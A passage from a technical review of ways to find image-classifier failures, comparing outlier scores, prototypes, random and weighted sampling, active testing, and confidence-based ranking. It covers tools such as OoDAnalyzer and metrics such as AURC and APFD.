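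In the toy pool, a program that starts in the large group picks the lone image second and one from the small group third. In larger, real pools, too, the image farthest from those already chosen is usually at the edge of the data after the first few choices, so the selection fills up with rare scenes, corrupted files and frames from a blocked lens. This is close to ranking by outlier score, except that each choice moves the search away from similar images, so ten frames from the same blocked lens would not all reach the top. A team that inspects the selection knows that every image in the pool is within a certain distance of one it has checked. That would be strong evidence about the rest of the pool if the model were right or wrong on whole neighbourhoods at once, which the method does not ensure.

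### Outliers beside ordinary images

An unusual image is hard to judge on its own. Before designing their tool, OoDAnalyzer, Chen and colleagues interviewed their collaborators, two machine learning experts and two doctors. These experts had often been unable to confirm that a flagged image was unusual until they compared it with the most similar training images. One such image was the white dog surrounded by white cats.

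OoDAnalyzer shows outliers in a grid of images, with similar ones close together. It projects the image embeddings onto a plane and assigns each image to a nearby cell so the images do not overlap. Darker borders mark higher outlier scores. The score comes from 30 simple classifiers trained on ten kinds of image feature, and it is high when their averaged prediction is spread over several classes. Users can view training and test images side by side or mixed in one grid. If the dataset is too large to display, the tool samples more heavily from sparse regions with many outliers than from dense regions with few, which keeps some ordinary images around the unusual ones.

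In one case study, an expert examined a classifier that distinguished five kinds of animal with 79.56% accuracy. Besides the dogs and cats confused by colour, he found cartoon cats and dogs misclassified as rabbits. The nearest training images were rabbits with prominent ears, and there were no cartoons nearby. He also found huskies misclassified as wolves and striped cats as tigers, and the training set had few or no images of either. Adding 92 images of dogs and cats in the missing colours, 51 of cartoons, 400 of huskies and 400 of tabby cats raised accuracy in steps to 89.12%.

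In the other case study, a network classified retinal scans by whether they showed a swelling called oedema. A doctor noticed that the model missed scans with small cavities but no obvious thickening of the retina, and that no training image near them had this combination. Accuracy rose from 90.47% to 93.02% after 57 such scans and altered copies of them were added to the training set. Adding scans with faint bright spots then brought it to 94.53%.

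Chen and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign that the experts had found the real causes. The gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same test images were used to decide what to add and to measure the improvement, and there was no comparison with adding the same number of random images. A third group of scans supports the design more directly. These scans had a high outlier score but no visible pattern in common, and the model had misclassified some of them. When the doctor looked at the nearest training images, he found that 3 of 16 had the wrong label, and he concluded that the scans were not out-of-distribution. If he had seen only the score, he would have looked for a kind of scan missing from the training data.

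Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, build the comparison into the classifier itself. They point out that an ordinary search for similar training images finds examples that played no part in the prediction. Their network predicts a class from an image's similarity to a fixed set of prototypes, all of them real training images. Training begins with random prototypes, equally many per class, and learns an importance weight for each. After every pass through the data, the program replaces the 30% with the lowest weights by other random training images of the same classes. The outlier score is one minus the average similarity to the closest prototypes:

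$$o(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k'}\sum_{k=1}^{k'} u_k(x)$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_{k'}$ are the $k'$ highest similarities, each between 0 and 1. An expert who receives a flagged image can therefore see which ordinary images it most resembles, and which regions of the two pictures match. In one missed tumour, the tissue looked more like a healthy prototype than like a diseased one.

The score finds some kinds of outlier much better than others. On a dataset of ten types of indoor and outdoor scene, the simplest version of the network, using the 20 closest prototypes, had an AUROC of 0.993 for photographs of flowers, 0.852 for the original scenes with unnatural colours, and only 0.692 for the same scenes with random strokes drawn over them. On tissue images with altered colours, the same version scored 0.358, which is worse than guessing, but 0.820 when it averaged over all the prototypes. A team that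 didn't know what kind of outlier to expect would have had no way to choose between the two settings. Chong and colleagues measured only whether the score separates altered from unaltered images, so the results don't show whether the network gets the flagged images wrong.

### What a random sample establishes

All the selections so far help people understand a pool, but a team cannot use them to determine how often the model fails, no matter how many images it inspects.

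Suppose a team draws 300 images at random, labels them and finds no failures. If the model failed on a share $p$ of the pool, the chance of this result would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance drops to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1%. For a sample of $n$ images with no failures, the bound is close to $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a sample of 300 with no failures, a pool of 10,000 images could still contain nearly 100 failures.

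The bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites an international safety standard whose strictest level allows a part in occasional use to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. Showing that a classifier errs no more often than that would take about 30,000 random images with no mistakes. Random sampling also often misses rare situations. If a situation occurs in one image out of 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including it.

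Finding no failures in 300 prototypes would not give such a bound. The calculation above assumes that each inspected image was as likely to be a failure as any other image in the pool. But MMD-critic chooses its prototypes by a fixed rule, so the images it passes over had no chance of being selected, and the model could fail on many of them without affecting the result.

Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics that shows how little it takes for this to matter. For $n$ images chosen from $N$, the expected squared error of the observed failure rate is approximately

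$$\text{MSE} \approx \mathbb{E}[\rho^2] \cdot \frac{N-n}{n} \cdot \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's correctness across the pool, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an image's being chosen and the model's being right on it. Take the invented pool of 10,000 road images with 500 failures. A set of 300 images with no failures in it corresponds to a correlation of just 0.04. So a method that slightly prefers images the model finds easy could return 300 clean prototypes from a pool on which the model fails 5% of the time. In a truly random draw of 300, the chance of that is about one in five million.

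Goldman and Tsotsos point out that the correlation cannot be estimated from the chosen images alone. Collecting more images is an inefficient remedy. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing half of the pool gives an estimate no better than 100 random images. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people, not randomly chosen, that was about as accurate as a random sample of 10.

### Reweighting an uneven sample

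A team can look for failures and measure their frequency with the same sample. It can draw more heavily from the outliers and correct for this afterwards, provided that it draws at random and records each image's probability of being selected.

In the road example, the outlier score flagged 300 images, with 120 failures among them. The other 9,700 images contain the remaining 380. The team inspects 150 random images from each part. It should find about 60 failures among the outliers and 6 among the rest, a raw failure rate of 22%, when the true rate is 5%. The correction is to divide each result by the probability $\pi_i$ that the image had of being inspected:

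$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

with $z_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise. Every outlier had a probability of 150/300, so each one found counts for 2 images in the pool. Every other image had a probability of 150/9,700 and counts for about 65. The estimate is $(60 \times 2 + 6 \times 64.7)/10{,}000$, or about 5%.

This makes the estimate less precise. Each failure among the ordinary images raises the estimate by two thirds of a percentage point, so finding 4 or 8 of them by chance instead of 6 would make the estimate 3.8% or 6.4%. The table compares ways to allocate the 300 labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

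| Images inspected | Average failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the whole pool | 15 | 1.24 points |
| 22 outliers, 278 others | 20 | 1.15 points |
| 150 outliers, 150 others | 66 | 1.53 points |
| all 300 outliers | 120 | no estimate possible |

The second row uses Neyman allocation, the most precise split, which divides the labels in proportion to each part's size times the standard deviation of the results within it. Its advantage over simple random sampling is small here because outliers make up only 3% of the pool and most failures lie elsewhere. An even split finds more than four times as many failures as a random sample and loses only 0.3 points of precision, which many teams would accept. Inspecting only outliers finds the most failures, but the other 9,700 images then have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

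The most precise split depends on the failure rates the team is trying to measure, so the team has to guess them from a small first sample or from the model's confidence. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend only on how the team drew the images.

### Active testing

A program can give each image its own probability of being drawn and revise those probabilities as labels come in, instead of fixing two groups in advance. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced this idea for evaluating models. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how large the tested model's error will be on each unlabelled image. The program then draws the next image, favouring those with larger predicted errors. A person labels it, and the surrogate can learn from the new label.

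A plain average of the errors found this way is biased, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The usual correction is the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which multiplies the error on the $m$-th of $M$ labelled images by

$$w_m = 1 - c_m\,\frac{r_m - 1}{r_m}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $r_m$ is the probability with which the program drew that image, divided by the average probability of all the images that were unlabelled at that point. If all remaining images were equally likely, the weight is 1. For the first of 300 draws from 10,000 images, an image with ten times the average probability gets a weight of 0.13, and one with half the average gets 1.97. The weights differ from simple inverse probabilities because the program never draws the same image twice. Every remaining image needs some chance of selection, so programs usually mix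 in a small uniform probability.

If the surrogate predicted every error exactly, drawing images in proportion to those errors would always beat random sampling, but with a poor surrogate, active testing can do worse. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that random sampling gave more accurate estimates than LURE for classifiers on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two collections of small photographs, using 500 labels per run and 1,000 runs. They suggest that the surrogate tracked the real errors poorly, so some images the model got badly wrong were unlikely to be selected and received very large weights when they were.

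Their own method adds another source of information. A separate model, in this case a general-purpose image classifier called CLIP, predicts a label for every image in the pool. Comparing the tested model's outputs with these predicted labels gives a provisional error $\tilde\ell_i$ for each image and an average $\tilde R$ over the whole pool. For each image that a person labels, the program then replaces the true error $\ell_i$ with

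$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

and applies the LURE weights. The subtracted part averages to zero over the pool, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the estimate stays unbiased even if CLIP is often wrong. If CLIP is often right, the corrected errors vary less than the original ones, and the estimate is more precise. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back LURE. The method beat both LURE and random sampling on the two image collections, except that with $\lambda = 1$ it only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. Here "error" means the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on how confident the model was, so the size of the gain may differ for a plain count of failures.

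Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for their method and for LURE, which earlier work mostly lacked. A team that has to show that a failure rate is below some limit needs a confidence interval more than a single best estimate. The intervals are exact only for large samples. In the experiments, 90% intervals from the new method needed no more labels than the alternatives to reach their stated coverage, and they were narrower.

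Another approach uses the surrogate to predict the model's error on every unlabelled image and averages the results. This can work well with very few labels. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) lists it among the unbiased methods, but Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that it is biased, because the surrogate's mistakes go directly into the estimate and nothing corrects them. Much of the work since 2025 tests language models rather than vision models, so there is still little evidence on images. Random sampling remains safer for a team that has not checked its surrogate.

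### The limit set by the pool

All these estimates describe the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) explains that the goal is to know the error over every input the model might receive, but this can't be computed, so the method estimates the error on a fixed set of inputs. The two errors differ only by chance if the pool is a random sample of the inputs the model will receive.

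A test set is seldom a random sample of the images a model will be used on. Goldman and Tsotsos describe one favourable case, in which a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, this collection can stand in for a random sample of the hospital's future images. Applying the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar. Datasets gathered from the internet are harder to treat as random samples, because images that are not online could not have been included. Goldman and Tsotsos also argue that test sets provide little statistical basis for showing that a model is safe. Part of their argument relies on a worst-case bound that covers every possible way of collecting images, including very bad ones. They limit the conclusion to settings where someone must prove that a failure rate is below a set threshold.

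Outlier scores and prototypes have the same limit, because both can only select images already in the pool. Ranking road images from one summer can find the oddest summer scene, but it can't show how the model handles snow. After Chen and colleagues had raised their animal classifier's accuracy to 89.12% through repairs, they enlarged the test set, including 1,000 images of leopards, a class absent from its training data. Accuracy fell to 84.21%. No method of selecting images from the earlier pool could have revealed the problem with leopards. Once they were added, OoDAnalyzer showed them as two dark regions among the tigers, and an expert recognized them at once.

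## Why unusual inputs and model errors are different sets

A classifier with no leopard class cannot label a leopard correctly, so the leopards were unusual inputs and failures at the same time. Selecting outliers works well when the two coincide like this. The argument that they usually do has three premises:

1. A model is reliable on inputs close to its training data.
2. It is unreliable on inputs far from its training data.
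3. The outlier score measures that distance.

If all three premises hold, high scores mark failures and low scores mark correct outputs. But if models often handle inputs far from their training data correctly, people who review the highest-scoring images will label odd images that the model already gets right. They will also miss ordinary-looking failures if models often fail close to their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* rejects the third premise for scores computed from a classifier. The other two premises can be false even if a score measures distance perfectly.

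### Errors close to the training data

Guérin and colleagues report that a ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier, misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, or 0.25%. Its error rate on the test set, which comes from the same source, was 6.3%, about 25 times as high. The model is usually right about ordinary images, but it still misclassifies many of them.

Larger and newer networks have the same problem on harder tasks. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv3, a large network, on ImageNet. Their most accurate version still misclassified 11.5% of the ordinary test images.

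Dario and colleagues call these mistakes "in-distribution errors" and observe that people can rarely tell what caused them. The white dog among the white cats was an exception, because the colours of its neighbours explained the mistake.

How often a model fails "close to" its training data also depends on how researchers define "close." Guérin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that new images almost never fall inside the smallest convex region that contains all the training images. Even an ordinary test image therefore requires some extrapolation, and only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Researchers also differ on how to classify adversarial attacks (images altered imperceptibly to make a model fail). In 2022, Guérin and colleagues counted them as out-of-distribution, while Dario and colleagues, with Guérin as a co-author, list them as a source of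 in-distribution errors. This choice affects how well the first premise seems to hold, even though the models behave the same either way.

### Correct outputs far from the training data

Guérin and colleagues also brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. This supports the second premise only as a tendency, since a team that flagged every image with doubled brightness would find a failure in only about one image out of five. Accuracy also falls gradually, with no obvious point at which an image starts to count as unusual.

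Harmless changes also cause problems for methods that monitor a whole data stream for changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) separates shifts that make a model worse from those that do not. It criticizes methods that assume a higher error rate after any shift, because they raise false alarms when the shift is harmless.

The second premise always holds for novel classes, because any label a classifier outputs is wrong when none of its labels fits the image. Most tests of OOD detectors have used such images.

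### A perfect detector of unusual inputs

Guérin and colleagues then tested what would happen if the third premise were true. They used three collections of small images as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three held novel classes from other collections, three held test images that were brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three held test images altered by adversarial attacks. Using a ResNet and a DenseNet classifier with each of the 27 pairings gave 54 combinations.

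The experimenters knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector, one that flagged every OOD image and nothing else, and compare its flags with the classifiers' errors. On novel classes its precision was 1, because every flagged image was necessarily an error. But its median recall over the 18 novel-class combinations was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The missed errors were all on ordinary test images. Recall and precision were both lower with altered and attacked images, because the classifiers got many of those images right.

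They also compared six real monitors. Two used features: the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which flags an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. The other four were the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, a method that clips unusually large activations first. The comparison came out differently depending on whether the monitors had to find OOD images or errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of errors, but not of OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was easiest to see when errors were the target. A team that picks a score by its published results on OOD detection may therefore pick the wrong one for finding failures. (For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, the experimenters used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which nobody could know in advance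 in a real project.)

Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out the training images that the classifier gets wrong when a monitor learns what is ordinary. Monitors normally learn from all the training images. In a two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 training images, many of the misclassified ones lay far from the rest of their class and made the boxes much larger. Leaving them out gave a simple version of Outside-the-Box a small gain in average recall of errors, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. Guérin and colleagues expected the change to help with choosing thresholds for other scores as well, but did not test this.

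### How the missed share depends on the mixture

A median recall just below 0.93 sounds close to good enough. It depends, though, on how many of the test images were novel. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that belong to novel classes, on which the model is always wrong, and let $e$ be its error rate on all other inputs. The errors then make up a share $q + (1-q)e$ of all inputs. A perfect OOD detector finds the novel ones and misses the rest, so the share of errors it misses is

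$$\frac{(1-q)\,e}{q + (1-q)\,e}$$

The table gives this share for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 ($e = 0.063$) and for Li and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier ($e = 0.115$).

| Share of inputs that are novel | Errors missed, $e = 0.063$ | Errors missed, $e = 0.115$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 36% | 51% |
| 1% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10,000 test images each, so a test that uses one as the novel set for the other has $q = 0.5$, the most favourable row of the table. Few real pools have such a high share of novel images. Images from the same cameras and streets as the training set may contain one novel object in a hundred frames, or fewer. At $q = 0.01$, the same detector and ResNet-34 would miss 86% of the errors. The detector misses more than half of the errors when $q$ is below $e/(1+e)$, which is about 6% for this model.

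The formula extends to unusual inputs that the model sometimes gets right. If its error rate on them is $a$ instead of 1, the missed share becomes

$$\frac{(1-q)\,e}{q\,a + (1-q)\,e}$$

and the precision of a perfect detector is simply $a$. For equal numbers of original and brightened CIFAR-10 images at a factor of 3, $a$ is 0.448. The detector would miss 12% of the errors, and 45% of its flagged images would be failures. At a factor of 2, it would miss 24%, and only 20% of the flagged images would be failures. This is why recall and precision both fell when Guérin and colleagues moved from novel classes to altered images.

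More accurate models do not necessarily change this. A lower $e$ reduces the missed share if everything else stays the same, but a model that makes fewer ordinary errors often handles more unusual images correctly too, which lowers $a$ and raises the missed share.

### What this means for the road images

In the invented pool of road images, 120 of the 300 flagged images were failures. This 40% rate is eight times the 5% expected from a random sample. But 380 of the pool's 500 failures, or 76%, were not flagged.

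Even a perfect ranking would have missed 200 of the failures, because only 300 images were inspected. The other 180 were missed because 180 of the 300 images selected using the score were unusual images that the model handled correctly.

A team that only needs examples of failures to study may find 120 enough. But the result is poor for a team that hopes to fix the flagged cases and trust the model on everything else, because the model fails on 3.9% of the 9,700 unflagged images, not much less than the 5% for the whole pool.

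### Judging scores by failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues, as Guérin and colleagues do, that researchers should judge such scores by the failures they find. It observes that most papers on OOD detection aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but measure how well a score recognizes images from another dataset. In its example, a classifier that tells apes from bears receives a picture of a kind of ape missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier called it an ape.

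Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower values are better. To compute it, they sort the images from most to least trusted, accept a growing share from the top, and average the error rate among the accepted images over all shares. Suppose the model is wrong on one of four images. If that image is ranked last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, averaging about 0.06. If it is ranked first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, averaging about 0.52. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the model makes fewer errors, which matters because some methods retrain the classifier and so change the set of errors there are to find.

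Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue, and tested them on ordinary images and several kinds of shifted ones. The values below, in thousandths, are for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
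|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Known classes, subclasses left out of training | 70.0 | 158 |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The outlier score did worse on every set of images from known classes and better on two of the three sets of new classes. The tests on new classes also left out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, so they did not penalize a score for missing those mistakes. Across all six datasets, the softmax probability, alone or averaged over several runs with dropout, was the best or close to the best method on everything except new classes.

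Rounding can hide this result. When a classifier is very confident, a computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds many of the largest probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the AURC of the softmax probability (lower is better) was 3.48 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis distance scored 1.48, so it would have looked like the better method at the default precision.

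Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared a wider range of scores on convolutional networks and transformers. Simple probability scores still did best at finding misclassified images. They used AURC and AUGRC, a replacement that *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposed to correct some of AURC's weaknesses. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found OOD methods poorly suited to detecting failures, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) treats this as an established result.

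The usual tests can favor a score that assigns high confidence to images the model misclassifies. They often report the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of its in-distribution images, a threshold that rejects only 5% of them must accept at least three quarters of the errors. A score that correctly assigns low confidence to misclassified images then needs a looser threshold, which lets in more OOD images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. Softmax probability did 27.54% worse than GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, when all validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified images did.

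An experiment by Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, makes it less likely that all of this is due to scores that measure unusualness badly. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these additions. The Mahalanobis distance detected the images with additions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77, but its AUROC for separating wrong diagnoses from right ones was only 0.52 to 0.62. The maximum softmax probability was much worse at detecting the additions, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, but better at detecting wrong diagnoses, with 0.62 to 0.66. Neither score was good at finding errors, and the datasets were small, with 478 images containing additions.

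### Combining the two kinds of score

If outlier scores and confidence scores find different failures, a team might do better by using both. Li and colleagues tested this on mixtures of ordinary and OOD images. Their system accepts an output only if its outlier score is below one threshold and its softmax probability is above another. An accepted output counts as a success if the image is ordinary and the predicted label is correct. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of ordinary images. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and Li and colleagues report the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. They also adapted AURC to two thresholds, using the pair with the lowest error rate at each level of coverage.

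Li and colleagues conclude that adding an outlier score to the softmax probability helps a lot when the OOD images are very different from the training images ("far"), such as handwritten digits, but little when they are similar ("near"). With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax probability alone achieved an F1 of 67.42 out of 100 on near images and 57.03 on far ones. The best additional score raised these to 67.67 and 59.16. For an ImageNet classifier, the best additional score reduced the adapted AURC by 6% on near images and 21% on far ones.

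Their results for DINOv3 fit that conclusion less well. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding an energy score with ReAct raised F1 slightly more on near images (from 75.42 to 76.82) than on far ones (from 84.38 to 85.33). The adapted AURC fell by 13% on near images and 18% on far ones. The weakness on near images may come partly from the features of older networks.

These gains are also somewhat overstated, because the search chooses thresholds using the labels of the test images. Adding a second threshold can never lower the best F1, since the search can set it loosely enough to reject nothing. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one mixture, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, and applied them to another, CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits. The softmax probability alone then achieved an F1 of 24.4, the outlier score alone 24.9, and both together 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the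 test images themselves, the combination would have reached 31.9. Poorly placed thresholds therefore lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it. A team that only ranks a stored pool can avoid much of this problem by taking some images from the top of each score's ranking.

### The case for looking for outliers anyway

Outlier scores can still help find failures. When a pool contains novel classes, the model gets every image of them wrong, and a confidence score can miss these errors, as with the deer that a road-user classifier confidently calls a car. These errors also differ from ordinary mistakes because the model will keep making them until someone adds the class. Even if they are only a few percent of the failures, a team may care about them more than about another hundred confusions between cars and vans.

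Outlier scores also work where failures are undefined. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to check and no labelled data. A team still collecting images for its first model is in that position because it has no outputs that could be wrong. A list of outliers can also remain useful when the model changes. Guérin and colleagues point out that a second network trained for the same task will have its own set of errors, but whether an image comes from the training distribution does not depend on the network. The list remains useful only if the scores come from features that stay fixed when the team retrains its model.

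Counting failures can also mislead, because it treats a correct diagnosis as a success even when the diagnosis depends on an irrelevant mark. Anthony and Kamnitsas found such cases by editing the rulers and annotations out of their test images, which made some correct diagnoses wrong. Selecting outputs by softmax probability even raised the share of these diagnoses among the accepted OOD images, because an irrelevant mark can make a classifier more confident. If clinics changed when they used rulers, some of these diagnoses could become errors, and a team that had inspected only the model's failures would have had no warning.

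## How many failures outlier ranking finds within a labelling budget

When a team labels from the top of a sorted pool until its budget runs out, comparing scores means comparing orders. Software testers already had a measure for ordered lists of tests, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). Researchers now apply it to neural networks by counting each wrong output as a fault. For $N$ inputs with $M$ failures at positions $t_1, \dots, t_M$ in the list,

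$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

Suppose a list of ten inputs has failures at positions 1, 2 and 7. The positions add up to 10, so APFD is 1 − 10/30 + 1/20, or about 0.72. A perfect order has the failures at 1, 2 and 3 and scores 0.85, the worst order scores 0.15, and random orders average 0.5. Even a perfect order falls short of 1 because it takes three labels to find three failures. In general, the maximum is $1 - p/2$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the model fails. A low APFD can therefore mean that the outlier score ranks inputs poorly or that the model fails often.

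APFD also averages over the whole list, most of which nobody will label. Failures at positions 2, 3 and 5 give the same APFD as failures at 1, 2 and 7, because both sets of positions add up to 10. But a team with two labels would find one failure in the first ranking and two in the second, while a team with five labels would find three in the first and two in the second.

If failures are the positives, APFD is just AUROC on a different scale:

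$$\text{APFD} = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,\text{AUROC}$$

Some papers instead use a ratio, adding up the running count of failures after each label and dividing by the same sum for a perfect order. For failures at 1, 2 and 7, this gives 23/27, or about 0.85. A perfect order scores 1, but random orders average 0.61 in this example. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* also calls this ratio APFD, so its figures look better than those from the formula above.

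### Surprise against confidence

That paper made an early comparison of the two kinds of score, using four classifiers trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The pool came from EMNIST, a compatible collection. Accuracy fell from 98–99% to 73–96% on EMNIST, so the new digits differed somewhat from the training data. The confidence score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. The outlier score was distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA).

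Entropy scored between 87.9% and 94.8% on the ratio measure, and DSA computed from the last layer scored within 0.6 percentage points of entropy for every classifier. Monte Carlo dropout did about as well. The choice of layer may explain why DSA and entropy scored so similarly, since distances measured in a network's last layer reflect much the same information as its output probabilities.

The same paper tested two networks that steer by camera, a case where neither softmax nor DSA applies. The networks predict a taxiing aircraft's distance and angle to the runway's centre line from simulated images. A prediction counted as a failure if its average error exceeded 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordering images by the variance of 100 dropout runs scored 86.2 for one network and 77.6 for the other, compared with a little over 50 for a random order. Images taken near an intersection, with no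 centre line in view, had high uncertainty.

Weiss and Tonella ran a much larger comparison to check earlier results for the Gini score, another measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They trained 100 classifiers on each of four datasets, three of small images and one of film reviews, and compared 39 scores. They tested each classifier on its ordinary test set and on a second pool that also included corrupted versions of the inputs, with changes such as noise, blur and altered brightness. The table shows APFD in percent for the image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

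| Score | MNIST | with corrupted | Fashion-MNIST | with corrupted | CIFAR-10 | with corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (LSA) | 87.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.9 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 53.0 |
| DSA | 92.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| Gini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Maximum probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

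All three outlier scores performed worse than the Gini score and the plain maximum probability in every comparison. The best of the three was DSA, which also accounts for how close the other classes are, while the other two measure only distance or density. On CIFAR-10, ranking by density was no better than random order. The Gini score and maximum probability did not differ significantly from each other.

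On the mixed pools, DSA nearly caught up on Fashion-MNIST, but its deficit hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and grew from 6 points to 18 on MNIST. Outlier scores might have been expected to catch up on these pools, because corruption moves images away from the training data.

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were right on only about 69% of ordinary images, so no order could have scored above 85. Converting the figures gives an AUROC of roughly 0.80 for the Gini score and 0.66 for DSA. To see how much this gap matters on a fixed budget, suppose that in the invented pool of 10,000 road images with 500 failures, the scores of failures and correct outputs follow bell curves with the same spread. With 300 labels, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 would find about 100 failures, one with 0.66 would find about 45, and random selection would find 15. On these assumptions, ranking by surprise is worth doing if nothing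 better is available, but the Gini score, a one-line formula on the model's output, finds about twice as many failures.

### Errors the model is confident about

Ranking images from least to most confident finds errors near decision boundaries, where the classifier splits its probability between classes. But an image that the model misclassifies with 0.99 confidence goes to the bottom of the list, among the easy cases, and the team will not reach it.

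In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these errors with a method called DuFP, which adds an atypicality score to a measure of ambiguity. Both use distances in the second-to-last layer. For each class, DuFP measures the distance from the new image to the $k$-th nearest training image in that class, where $k$ is a fixed fraction of the class size. If all classes are equally large, ambiguity depends only on the ratio between the distance to the predicted class and the distance to the strongest rival class. Atypicality depends only on the distance to the predicted class.

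Suppose an ordinary image is 0.2 from its predicted class and 0.6 from the nearest rival. An image at 0.2 and 0.22 is ambiguous, but it has the same atypicality score as the ordinary image. An image at 0.6 and 1.8 is far from every class, but only its atypicality score reflects this, because its distances have the same 1 to 3 ratio as the ordinary image's. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and adds them with weights of 80% for ambiguity and 20% for atypicality.

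This can recover confident errors only if they are isolated. The white dog among the white cats would probably score low on both counts.

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in ordinary, corrupted and adversarially attacked versions. Among 22 competing methods, DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. The table shows the change from ordering by maximum probability to ordering by DuFP. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

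| Dataset | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 → 87.5 | 54.8 → 55.9 | 51.6 → 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 → 78.8 | 70.0 → 72.5 | 49.6 → 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.7 → 90.9 | 87.8 → 90.0 | 50.3 → 65.8 |
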